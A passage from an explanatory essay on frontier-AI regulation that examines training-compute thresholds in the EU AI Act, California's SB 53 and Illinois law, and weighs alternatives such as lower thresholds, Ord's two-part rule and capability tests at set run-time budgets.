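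This answers the GPT-5 example well, because a filter doesn't have to rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5 as long as it selects both. The filter fails when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, as Ord's $10^{24}$ model would. The defense therefore works better for the EU, which has a lower threshold and, unlike California, can designate other models. The California legislature acknowledged this weakness in the law itself, noting that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

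Fixed thresholds can also cover too many models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the best models of their time. A regulator could then review reports on mediocre large models and miss a smaller model that performs better when given a large run-time budget.

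Regulators don't treat the threshold as exact. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission as calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission was describing the lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, but the remark applies equally to the higher threshold.

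### Alternatives to a single threshold

The simplest change would be to lower the threshold to account for run-time gains. Suppose lawmakers want to cover any model that could match a $10^{26}$ model by using 100 times its normal run-time compute. At Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate of 1.4, that increase is equivalent to 27 times more training compute, so the threshold should be about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$. At the corrected token rate of 1.16, the factor is 53 and the threshold is $1.9 \times 10^{24}$. Either threshold would cover many more models, most of them harmless, and a disputed exchange rate would determine which companies the law applies to.

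Ord describes a two-part rule that would cover fewer models. It would apply to every model above $10^{26}$ operations of pre-training, and to models above a lower threshold, such as $10^{24}$, only if their developers had trained them to use large run-time budgets. He points out that this would make the law more complicated and its boundary less clear. Most new language models now have some reasoning training, so the lower threshold might soon apply to nearly all of them.

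He also suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of what models can do with large run-time budgets. A law could name the tasks and require results at, say, $100 and $10,000 per attempt, with stricter rules for any model that exceeds a set score at either budget. This would treat a small model with a large budget the same as a large model with equal abilities. But the budgets would need regular updates as prices fall, and the results would depend on how well testers elicited the model's abilities. Such tests also come too late to decide who should report a training run before it starts.

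The two approaches can work together. A fairly low compute threshold could trigger notification and a standard set of tests, and the test results could trigger the expensive duties. Companies might accept a low threshold more readily if crossing it meant only a short report. Ord also mentions regulating the company instead of the individual model, because this would also cover models that a developer never releases.

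The EU could adopt capability tests without rewriting the Act. Article 51 already bases the classification on high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can add benchmarks and change the thresholds. Until it does, only training compute triggers the duty to notify, so the Commission would have to learn of a capable model below the threshold in another way, such as through an alert from its scientific panel.

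California would need new legislation to change its definition of a frontier model. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition. Under SB 53, the department must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply to them, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three criteria favor training compute over a capability test, so the department may well recommend keeping a compute threshold and changing only the number.
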